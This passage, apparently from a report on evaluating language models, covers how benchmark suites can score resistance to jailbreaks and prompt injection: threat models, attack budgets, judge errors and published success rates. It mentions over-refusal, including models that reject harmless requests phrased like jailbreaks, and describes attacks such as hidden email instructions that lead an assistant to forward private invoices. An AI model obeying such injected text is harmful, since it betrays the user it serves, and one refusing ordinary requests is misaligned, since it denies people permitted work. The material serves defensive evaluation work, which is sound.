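The figure for Claude Opus 5 is calculated from its rounded accuracy of 61% and net score of 37. Only Google's later model was less likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. Anthropic's net score improved because greater knowledge outweighed the more frequent guessing. Google's two models were tested before and after the change of questions, and Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that differences between index versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The change probably doesn't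 account for a drop from 50% to 11%, but it makes the exact size of the drop uncertain.

The benchmark may not have caused Google's improvement. Developers had their own reasons to reduce false statements, and some were already training models that abstained. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often abstained on SimpleQA, in August 2025, about three months before AA-Omniscience appeared. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead at the benchmark's launch to its low hallucination rates, which the new score can't have caused. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in September 2025, makes the benchmark's effect even harder to isolate.

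A lower hallucination rate may also come from better instruction following, because the AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to admit ignorance. An evaluator could check this by asking the same questions without that instruction. If a new model abstains more only when the instruction is present, customers who leave it out of their prompts will see little of the improvement.

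## Deciding whether a general suite should score adversarial robustness

An evaluator can score accuracy, consistency and abstention with little more than a set of tasks. Scoring adversarial robustness also requires an attacker. Researchers use the term for three different properties, so a builder has to know which one a test measures before deciding whether to include that test in a general suite.

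### Three properties with the same name

The oldest meaning of adversarial robustness is giving right answers on inputs that someone has altered to mislead the model. For example, a model might label an altered film review negative even though the review still praises the film. The 2021 paper *Adversarial GLUE* introduced AdvGLUE, a test built by applying 14 attack methods to tasks from GLUE. About 90% of the altered examples were unusable because the changes affected the meaning or misled human annotators too. On the examples that remained after filtering, every model tested still scored far below its accuracy on unaltered questions.

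Jailbreak tests measure whether a model keeps refusing prohibited requests when the user applies pressure. They usually have no answer key, so the evaluator has to judge whether a reply gave the attacker anything harmful. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that, for Google's Gemma models, counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success overstated harmful successes by a factor of 2 to 3, and by a factor of 6 to 16 for attacks reused on a different generation of the model.

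In prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the model should carry on with the user's task. Resisting the injection therefore has little to do with refusing. In the INFUSE tests of 19 models, Nguyen and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 19.6%, but no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

| Property | Who attacks | What the model should do | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
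| Right answers on altered inputs | Whoever supplies the input | Give the same correct answer as before | A spam filter passes a reworded scam |
| Refusal under pressure | The user | Withhold prohibited content | A chatbot writes the scam email |
| Keeping to the user's task | Someone whose text the model reads | Ignore the hidden instruction and finish the task | An email assistant forwards a private invoice |

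A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A model that refuses every dangerous request might still forward an invoice for an attacker, because forwarding an invoice is harmless when the user asks for it. When Nguyen and colleagues applied filters designed for chat safety to test cases with high attack success, about 44% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 58.2% without a defence. Ren and colleagues also found that more capable models did better on AdvGLUE but slightly worse on jailbreaks.

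Some models do well against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports consistently negligible jailbreak success against Anthropic's Claude models, and in the public prompt injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5. But a buyer can't assume that a model that resists one will resist the other, and some developers already test the two separately. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports testing its family of open models on 88 safety tasks in chat and another 311 with agents, including prompt injection.

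A single jailbreak score can hide large differences between categories of harmful request. Attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time overall, but the rate was 52.8% for attacks seeking misinformation and at or near zero for four other categories.

### Writing the threat model

By fixing the attacker's goal, access and budget, a threat model turns "resists attacks" into something an evaluator can test. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks, provide categories for the first two. They list four goals for attacks on generative AI:

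- Availability: stopping other people from using the system properly.
- Integrity: making the system work towards the attacker's objective.
- Privacy: obtaining restricted information.
- Misuse: getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

They also distinguish four kinds of access. An attacker may control some of the training data, send queries to the model, change material the model will read, or modify the model. In a jailbreak, the attacker usually sends queries in order to misuse the model. In a prompt injection, the attacker controls something the model reads, and may aim to compromise availability, integrity or privacy.

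The taxonomy also covers what the attacker knows, from everything about the model (white-box) to almost nothing (black-box). It doesn't classify attacks by budget, so a suite builder has to add the budget. The following threat model is for a hypothetical suite that tests email assistants.

| Part | Choice for the email suite |
|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises the user's inbox and can send replies without asking |
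| Goals | Make it send private information to an outsider (privacy); make it send a message that the user didn't request (integrity) |
| Access | The attacker can email the user and can practise on an account of their own, but can't log in as the user or alter the model |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows which product the user has, but not its hidden instructions |
| Budget | 50 emails and one working day for each goal |
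| Success | The assistant takes the action; merely quoting or discussing the attacker's text doesn't count |
| Settings | The product's default instructions and filters stay on |
| Ordinary work | The assistant does the same tasks without an attack, so that a broken assistant doesn't look secure |

This threat model doesn't cover a user who tries to make the assistant write a scam email. The suite would need a second threat model for that case, because the attacker is the user and the goal is misuse.

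Changing one condition in a threat model can change the score considerably. Dziemian and colleagues made attacks easier by letting attackers see the whole conversation, but harder by requiring them to conceal the attack. Their success rates therefore can't be compared with those in INFUSE, where the researchers planted attacks from 56 predefined scenarios.

Robustness scores can also depend on how the model is set up. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes tests that kept the harmful request and the jailbreak the same but gave the model different personas. It concludes that a single success rate measured in the model's plain state can give an incomplete picture of its robustness. A company that gives its email assistant a cheerful personality may therefore get a different result from the published one.

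### Where existing frameworks put attacks

Researchers disagree about whether resistance to attack is part of robustness, part of safety or a separate property. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) places it under safety. Its robustness dimension covers repeated runs, unfamiliar data and changes made without hostile intent. A model could therefore earn the top robustness band, "excellent", and still be easy to jailbreak.

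*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a template from Meta for documenting evaluations, lists robustness, adversarial robustness and safety separately. But its definition of plain robustness includes stability under "adversarial manipulation", so two evaluators could file the same test under different headings.

An older scheme, from Chen's (2021) NIST workshop talk *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models*, puts all robustness on a single scale of four levels. The first is performance on test sets prepared in advance, such as naturally corrupted images. The second adds inputs optimised to fool the model using one type of attack, and the third uses several types. The fourth is robustness that doesn't depend on particular inputs. A language model can handle typos almost perfectly and still follow a hidden instruction, so passing a lower level doesn't mean it will pass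 a higher one.

The disagreement partly reflects a division between two professions. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), safety specialists have traditionally tried to prevent a system from doing harm, mostly accidental, to the world around it, while security specialists protect the system from malicious people. If a jailbroken chatbot writes a scam email, its security has failed, and the harm to whoever falls for the scam is a safety problem, so a suite could reasonably list jailbreak resistance under either heading.

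The heading used for adversarial results matters less than whether readers can find them. Safety is a good heading for jailbreaks, where a failure produces harmful content, but an awkward one for AdvGLUE, because misreading an altered film review does little harm. A column labelled "prompt injection success rate" avoids this problem because its meaning is clear under any heading.

### The case for scoring it

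Agents now spend much of their time reading text written by strangers. Vassilev and colleagues trace many vulnerabilities to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes prompt injection through text from strangers as an application security problem, not just conversational misuse. When the model can run commands or send email, a hidden instruction can do damage that someone reading the model's answers would not notice in time. The attacks in INFUSE included data theft, privilege escalation and corruption of the system the agent was working on.

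Average scores are a poor measure of this danger because, as Qi and colleagues point out, an attacker may be able to trigger a very rare failure every time. The results for three Gemini models in *ForesightSafety Bench* show how much an ordinary safety score can miss.

| Model | Violations without an attack | Violations under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33% | 33.07% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.33% | 1.73% |
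| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.33% | 3.53% |

The two Flash models' scores differ by one percentage point without an attack and by 31 points under jailbreak. A buyer who saw only the scores without an attack would have little reason to prefer either model.

An early version of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark tested 39 systems, and none scored better under attack than on ordinary safety. Three earned "Very Good" for ordinary safety, but none got above "Good" for resisting jailbreaks. In the later version, from Maple and colleagues, a few models scored better under attack than on ordinary safety.

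When no common suite scores adversarial robustness, buyers have to rely on developers' own tests. *K2-Horizon* reports results for its own model and three rivals on the same agent tasks, so a buyer can compare those four but not a fifth. A newer version of a model may also be less secure than the last. In the Gemma study, attacks succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2 in every repetition, reaching 33.7% on average, before the rate fell with Gemma 4. The researchers suspect that adding image input disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but they haven't established this. Someone who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for better answers would have accepted weaker defences without knowing it.

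### Objections and replies

Cost kept attacks out of HELM and is still the most practical objection to including them. INFUSE took 1,380 attack runs per model before any tests of defences, and the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues had 464 participants. A general suite needs less testing if it only has to separate weak models from strong ones. Success rates in that competition differed by a factor of 17. At those rates, an evaluator making 200 comparable attempts on each model would expect about one success against the strongest and 17 against the weakest. That sample is too small to rank models with similar scores, so the suite should report them as tied.

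Ageing is a more serious problem. Scores show when a capability test is saturated, but a model can score well on an old attack test and still be vulnerable to newer attacks. In the Gemma study, attacks found on one generation produced harmful results on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, so a fixed set of attacks found on Gemma 2 would have made its successors look safer than they were.

A builder can reduce this problem by replacing attacks regularly and dating every score. Dziemian and colleagues plan recurring updates to their benchmark. They also found that attacks that worked on the most robust models succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on others, whereas attacks that worked on vulnerable models rarely succeeded on more robust ones. A set of attacks developed against the most robust models may therefore stay useful for longer. Even so, updates can't guarantee that a test remains hard.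 On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an evolving safety benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, so the test can't rank those two, though it still identifies weaker models such as Mistral Large, which scored 0.17.

Publishing a benchmark could also give attackers material to use. The builder can publish the threat model, the types of attack and the scores while keeping the inputs private. Bordes and colleagues note that hidden test sets in general also prevent developers from optimising for the test, but make the results harder to reproduce. An outside auditor with access to the inputs could check the results. Withholding too much makes the scores useless to buyers. MLCommons removed the names of the 39 systems from its early results, so readers learned that resistance was generally weak but not which systems to avoid.

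Another objection is that a model's score may not describe the product people use, because companies add their own filters and instructions. In INFUSE, for example, a defensive instruction in the prompt reduced attack success on the difficult cases from 58.2% to 14.3%, a larger difference than the gap between the best and worst models in the full test. The instruction's effect on ordinary work varied between models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that defences added around open models helped against simple attacks but less against long, complex jailbreaks. The best response is to test each model twice, once with minimal instructions and once with a standard defence that the suite publishes. Buyers could then see how resistant the model is and how much it gains from protection. The influence of surrounding software is not a reason to leave robustness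 out, since it also affects accuracy and nobody proposes dropping that.

The strongest objection is that many companies don't need the property. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that for most of them attacks are unlikely or other defences are better. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

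(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z,

which simplifies to z = pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. If attacks are rarer, even less loss of accuracy is acceptable. They also point out that robust training can cost more than a hundred times as much as ordinary training.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error. If it costs 20 times as much, the same comparison justifies using a robust model with an accuracy of only about 79%. The training cost matters much less to someone choosing between two finished models, because the developers have already paid it. Robustness may also not reduce accuracy as assumed, since capability and resistance to attack are only weakly related among current language models.

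Their advice on cheaper defences is more convincing. Requiring the user's approval before an email assistant sends anything makes it much safer, whichever model it uses. A company that summarises its own meeting notes may reasonably ignore attacks. But a buyer has to know how vulnerable a model is to decide whether such defences are enough, and few companies can find out for themselves. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

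Some critics make a narrower version of this objection, arguing that the answers jailbreaks produce are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical part of the system, so it matters if an attacker can break it. Their argument becomes stronger as models improve, because a jailbreak that produces a useless recipe today could produce a working one with a more capable model.

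Together, the objections are good reasons not to force every user to care about attacks, but weaker reasons to publish no robustness score.

### Choosing where the score goes

A suite builder can include adversarial robustness in the general score, report it in a separate column, or leave it to a specialist suite. Bordes and colleagues distinguish evaluations by purpose, and the best placement differs among three of the purposes they identify: selecting a model, approving it for deployment, and improving it during development.

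| Placement | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the general score | Choosing a model for one type of product that faces known attacks | Good results elsewhere can hide a serious weakness |
| Separate column | Comparing general models for many possible uses | Readers may look only at the headline ranking |
| Specialist suite | Approving high-risk systems and improving defences | Most buyers never see it |

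Putting attacks in the general score makes them hard to ignore, and it suits the email suite because almost every email assistant reads messages from strangers. But the total can still hide a weak result. Suppose resistance to attack counts for 10% of the total and accuracy for 90%. A model that resists 60% of attacks instead of 95% loses 3.5 points, which it can recover with less than four extra points of accuracy. Raza and colleagues avoid this by reporting eight dimensions separately, with a few overriding rules. For example, an unsafe-action rate of 20% or more puts a system in the lowest safety band, however well it does on the other safety tests.

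A separate column suits a general suite better, because its builder doesn't know who will use the model or what attackers will want from it. The company with the meeting notes can skip the column, and the one with the email assistant can read it first. Raza and colleagues mark a dimension as "not applicable" when no suitable test exists, instead of giving it a zero. A general suite could write "not tested" for models it hasn't attacked yet, and update the column on its own schedule without changing any model's total.

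The robustness column should show the actual rates of unsafe answers. MLCommons defines a "Resilience Gap" as the difference between a system's ordinary safety performance and its performance under jailbreak, using the same grading rubric for both. A system that gives unsafe answers 40% of the time in both conditions has no gap, but it shouldn't count as resilient. The suite should also score over-refusal and ordinary task success alongside robustness, because in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, strongly aligned models often resisted attacks but had more refusals or silent failures.

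Specialist suites can use stronger attackers and more precise threat models. The research organisation FAR.AI launched one in July 2026, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This ranking is more useful than a general suite's robustness column to a developer deciding whether its safeguards are good enough for release, but a shop can't use it to predict how its email assistant will handle a hostile message.

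A general suite today should probably score prompt injection and jailbreaks in separate columns, with links to specialist results where they exist. Combining the two would hide which kind of attacker a model can handle. There is less reason for a general suite to include a column for accuracy on altered inputs, because AdvGLUE scores largely follow capability. A suite for spam filters would still need one, since spammers have an incentive to keep rewording their messages until one gets through.

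## Measuring resistance to attack within a fixed budget

An attacker with unlimited time might succeed against almost any model, so an evaluator fixes a budget, uses it the same way on every model, and reports how often the attacks succeeded.

### Six steps from a goal to a score

Take the email assistant whose threat model allows the attacker 50 emails and one working day per goal. An evaluator could test it as follows:

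1. Choose the goals. Write, say, 500 specific outcomes that the attacker wants, such as getting the assistant to forward a particular invoice to an outsider, and check that each would do harm.
2. Fix the budget. Set the number of attempts per goal, the attacker's access, and any computing time or helper models the attacker may use.
3. Run the attacks. Use the settings that customers get, and save every reply.
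4. Judge the outcomes. Software can search the outbox for the forwarded invoice, but a person or a second model has to decide whether a jailbroken reply contains anything harmful.
5. Run harmless controls. Give the assistant the same tasks without an attack, along with innocent messages that resemble attacks.
6. Report the uncertainty. Publish the rate with its margin of error, the number of goals, the budget and the date.

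*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack success rate usually measures the share of goals reached, although its name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. If the attacker reaches ten of 500 goals, the rate is 2%, even after nearly 25,000 attempts. This is pass@k for the attacker, because one successful attempt is enough for a goal to count.

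### How the rate grows with attempts

If each attempt at a goal has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But a single-attempt success rate of 1% can also mean that the attack always works on 1% of the goals and never on the rest, in which case the success rate after 100 attempts is still 1%.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal has a 1% chance per attempt | 1% of goals always succeed, the rest never |
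|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish these two models. Published results for real models fall between the two patterns. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for the other two models come from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The last column is extrapolated from the single-attempt rate by assuming that every attempt is independent and equally likely to work.

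| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

All the predictions are too high, most likely because some goals are much harder to reach than others. An evaluator therefore has to measure the 100-attempt rate and can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate. The single-attempt rate alone would mislead a buyer more than the predictions would, since it makes Opus 4.5 look more than ten times as resistant as it was to an attacker who kept trying.

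Studies sometimes compare attack success rates based on different numbers of attempts without making the difference clear. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one that reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The new attack was counted as successful if any of 392 responses per goal succeeded, while the older attack had only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would reach a 98% success rate with 392 independent responses.

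Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model. With 50 tries at a very high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported 31% for the same requests with one try, and 88% for its best jailbreak with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over a plain request probably came from the extra tries.

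Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two attack methods on the small open model Vicuna. The first succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 responses per goal, and the second on 32% with a single response. When both had at most five responses, the first method's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, and the test had only 50 goals, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. The sensible precaution is to publish success rates at several budgets and give plain requests the same number of tries as the attacks.

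### What the queries cost

Suppose a suite tests 30 models on 500 goals. A fixed attack set with one input per goal needs 30 × 500 = 15,000 queries, while an adaptive attack with 200 queries per goal needs 200 times as many, or 3 million.

At one cent a query, the fixed set's 15,000 queries would cost $150 and the adaptive attack's 3 million would cost $30,000, which a well-funded suite could afford. For agents, at the average of $1.84 a run that Narayanan reports for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the fixed set would cost about $28,000 and the adaptive attack about $5.5 million. If each attempt also takes one call to a model that writes the attack and one to a model that judges the reply, the adaptive attack needs 9 million queries instead of 3 million.

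The evaluator can stop working on a goal once an attack succeeds. A goal with a 5% chance per attempt takes about 20 attempts on average, while a goal that never succeeds takes all 200. Robust models are therefore the most expensive to test. A builder who can't pay for the full design has several cheaper options:

| Design | Queries | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set on all 30 models | 15,000 | Doesn't test attackers who adapt |
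| Fixed set on all 30, adaptive attack on five | 515,000 | 25 models have no adaptive score |
| Adaptive attack on all 30, with 100 goals and 50 attempts | 150,000 | Margin of error near 8 points for a rate of 20% |
| Adaptive attack on all 30, with 500 goals and 200 attempts | 3,000,000 | Cost |

For a general suite, the 150,000-query design is probably the best use of the budget. It gives every model a score against adaptive attacks, and differences between models are often much larger than eight points.

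The evaluator can also fix what counts as a success and measure how much money it takes to achieve. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes one such test, which ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, looking for a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI reports as a cost above $14,200. Dollars are easier to relate to a real attacker than percentages, but these figures depend on the search used, and a better search might find a jailbreak for less.

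### What a fixed attack set can and cannot show

A fixed set of attack inputs gives every model the same test, so differences in score don't come from variation in the attacker's performance. Other researchers can repeat the test if the inputs are available, and a developer can run it on each new version to see whether an old weakness has returned. A successful attack also proves that the model fails on that input.

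A failed attack proves much less about a model's robustness than a successful one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness by the worst result that any permitted input can cause. Nobody can search all the inputs to a language model, so an attack test only shows that the worst case is at least as bad as what the attacker found. A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

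Researchers working on image classifiers could detect a weak attack by letting it change the whole image. It should then always fool the classifier, so a failure meant something was wrong with the test. There is no such easy check for language models. According to Schwinn and colleagues, automated attacks often fell well short of 100% success even against undefended models, and human jailbreakers did better. Defences that looked strong in their original tests have often failed against adaptive attackers, who got past more than 50 published defences in earlier robustness research. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer such re-tests for language models because the re-tests cost so much more.

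Automated attackers have improved since then. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, adjusting its approach after each reply. The attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while people succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI reported these figures itself and keeps the attacker private, so outside evaluators can't yet use it to test other companies' models.

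Schwinn and colleagues recommend simpler tests that each target one narrow goal, because many benchmarks combine several kinds of harm into one score. These include copyright infringement, which some developers never trained their models to avoid, so a model that reproduces a song on an ordinary request may look vulnerable to attack. The researchers also suggest choosing goals that software can check, such as whether a model reveals a secret key. If the developer trains the model to reveal the key on a preset input, the evaluator also knows that a successful attack exists. The email suite could similarly put a unique phrase in a private message and count how often it reaches an outsider.

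Narrow tests can miss real threats. People have found weaknesses by hand that automated attacks missed, and real attackers have to deal with a whole product, including its filters. A secret-key test is therefore a good way to compare attacks and defences, but it gives little information about how often a model would help someone commit fraud.

Persistent attacks also change which models look safest. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models, comparing attacks made in one message with attacks that continued over a conversation.

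| Model | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro did worst in the single-message test but far better than Gemini 3 Pro in the conversation test. Attacks on Nova Micro succeeded less often over a conversation than in a single message. Persistence alone can't explain this, because an attacker can always stop after one message. The two tests must have differed in their goals, their opening messages or how Cisco judged them. The conversation test was fairly small, with 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model if Cisco divided them evenly, which gives a margin of error of up to ten points. The largest differences are well beyond this margin, so the single-message ranking is a poor guide to the conversation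 ranking.

### Three designs in use

The version of MLCommons' AILuminate jailbreak benchmark that Maple and colleagues describe has 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They tested about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept only those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models. Among these, they preferred prompts that most of the other models handled safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 from the top 75 for each hazard.

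The results cover 11 kinds of attack, each sent in a single message and not adjusted to the model's replies. MLCommons keeps the attacks private so that developers can't train on them. The judge, a group of language models, scores each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and on whether it helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, a reply that gets a 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

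The average rise from 11.08% to 18.65% unsafe replies hides large differences between hazards.

| Hazard | Unsafe replies without an attack | Unsafe replies under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Without an attack, models gave unsafe replies about 13 times as often on sexual content as on violent crime. Under attack, the two rates were almost equal. Each rate without an attack comes from only 192 replies (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crime represents three unsafe replies. Even so, sampling error would have to be enormous to explain the rise to 16.67% under attack.

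Scale AI's retired benchmark relied on people throughout. Ten full-time testers wrote the 1,000 prompts, and they wrote 91.5% of these without targeting a particular model. Someone who had seen no model responses chose the final set. Two people rated each reply, and a serious violation counted only if three specialists agreed.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the eight models, with 8 ± 8 serious violations. GPT-4 Turbo came sixth with 20 ± 11, so even first and sixth place are hard to separate. GPT-4o came last with 67 ± 17, clearly worse than the top six. Human judging on this scale is expensive, and the models date from 2024, but few later benchmarks have checked individual replies so carefully.

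Developers' system cards, the documents that they publish with new models, now contain some of the most detailed results for prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer control. Schneier quotes the rates for several models when the attacker has 15 attempts:

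| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacks' success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A single prompt injection score for this model could therefore be 0% or 78.6%, depending on the setting tested.

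Other developers publish less. A VentureBeat comparison in spring 2026 found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks and that Google published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic has an interest in publishing a table that its own models lead, so independent results are useful. Gray Swan has also launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Differences this large are useful to a buyer even if the exact rates are uncertain.

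### When the judge is wrong

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how replies are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested one family of attacks on three models. A program that looked for known refusal phrases, and counted any reply without one as a success, counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%). A language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing counted four (2.7%). The researchers also read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

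No judge was always the strictest. For another attack, a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, counted no successes, while the language model judge counted 56 out of 150. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared the success rates originally reported for several attacks with the rates when three judges had to agree. Rates fell most for attacks whose original judges had been the most lenient, so part of the apparent difference between attacks came from the judging.

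Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these errors. If an attack truly succeeds at a rate a, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes but wrongly counts a share f of failures, the expected result is

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a).

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. The measured success rate is nevertheless 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes for the first, but 90% and 30% for the second. An evaluator who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would not notice this difference in its errors.

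False alarms matter most when attacks rarely work. Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, and most of the reported successes are mistakes. Allowing more attempts per goal makes this worse. If a judge counts a random 1% of failed replies as successes, an attack that never works will appear to reach 63% of its goals within 100 attempts.

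Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. A program that checks replies for refusal phrases counted every request as succeeding at least once, while a language model used as a judge counted half. The researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. The program was counting some incoherent replies as successes.

AILuminate's judge makes many mistakes too. In a calibration set of 859 replies, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates can't both apply to the main test, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of replies, and it flagged only 18.65% of replies under attack. It probably flags a smaller share of safe replies in the main test, but nobody can correct the published results without knowing that share.

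Human labels also have limits. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 calibration replies and agreed closely on which were unsafe (0.88), but only one person labelled each of the rest. Maple and colleagues respond by grading each model relative to a reference model, which removes some errors that affect all models equally, but not errors that affect one model more than another. A suite should have people label a random sample of replies from every model, and should publish the judge's error rates for each model.

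Some measurement errors come from the choice of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests on which models "failed" 31% to 52% of the time with no jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the politics category clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A high success rate without any attack therefore suggests that some requests may be harmless.

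### When the attacks suit some models better than others

An attack developed on one model may work unusually well on that model and make it look weaker than other models. AILuminate's rules exclude any model used to create the attacks, but Maple and colleagues discovered after testing that they had included one. Qwen 2.5 7B had generated prompts for one attack and was also used to help choose the strongest attack settings. They kept the model in the results, warned that its score might be too pessimistic, and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change its grade.

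Testers' experience with a model can bias results in either direction. Scale's testers had practised most on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale noted that the testers might know those models' weaknesses, but that the models might also have been trained on similar attacks.

Training against the attacker used in the test makes a model look stronger than it is. OpenAI has trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks since GPT-5.3. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 3.1% of the time. The two tests used different kinds of injection, so training may not explain the whole difference, but 0.05% is not the model's failure rate against attacks in general.

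This kind of bias shows when a model's rank changes sharply from one attacker to another. Benchmark designers can check for it by using attacks from at least two unrelated sources and publishing the results for each source separately.

### When refusal passes for robustness

A model that refuses everything will resist every jailbreak. Maple and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to recognise the style of jailbreaks and reject harmless requests written in the same style. This might be why three of their eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, but they can't yet say whether those models recognised the attacks, failed to understand them, or wrote replies that the judge misclassified.

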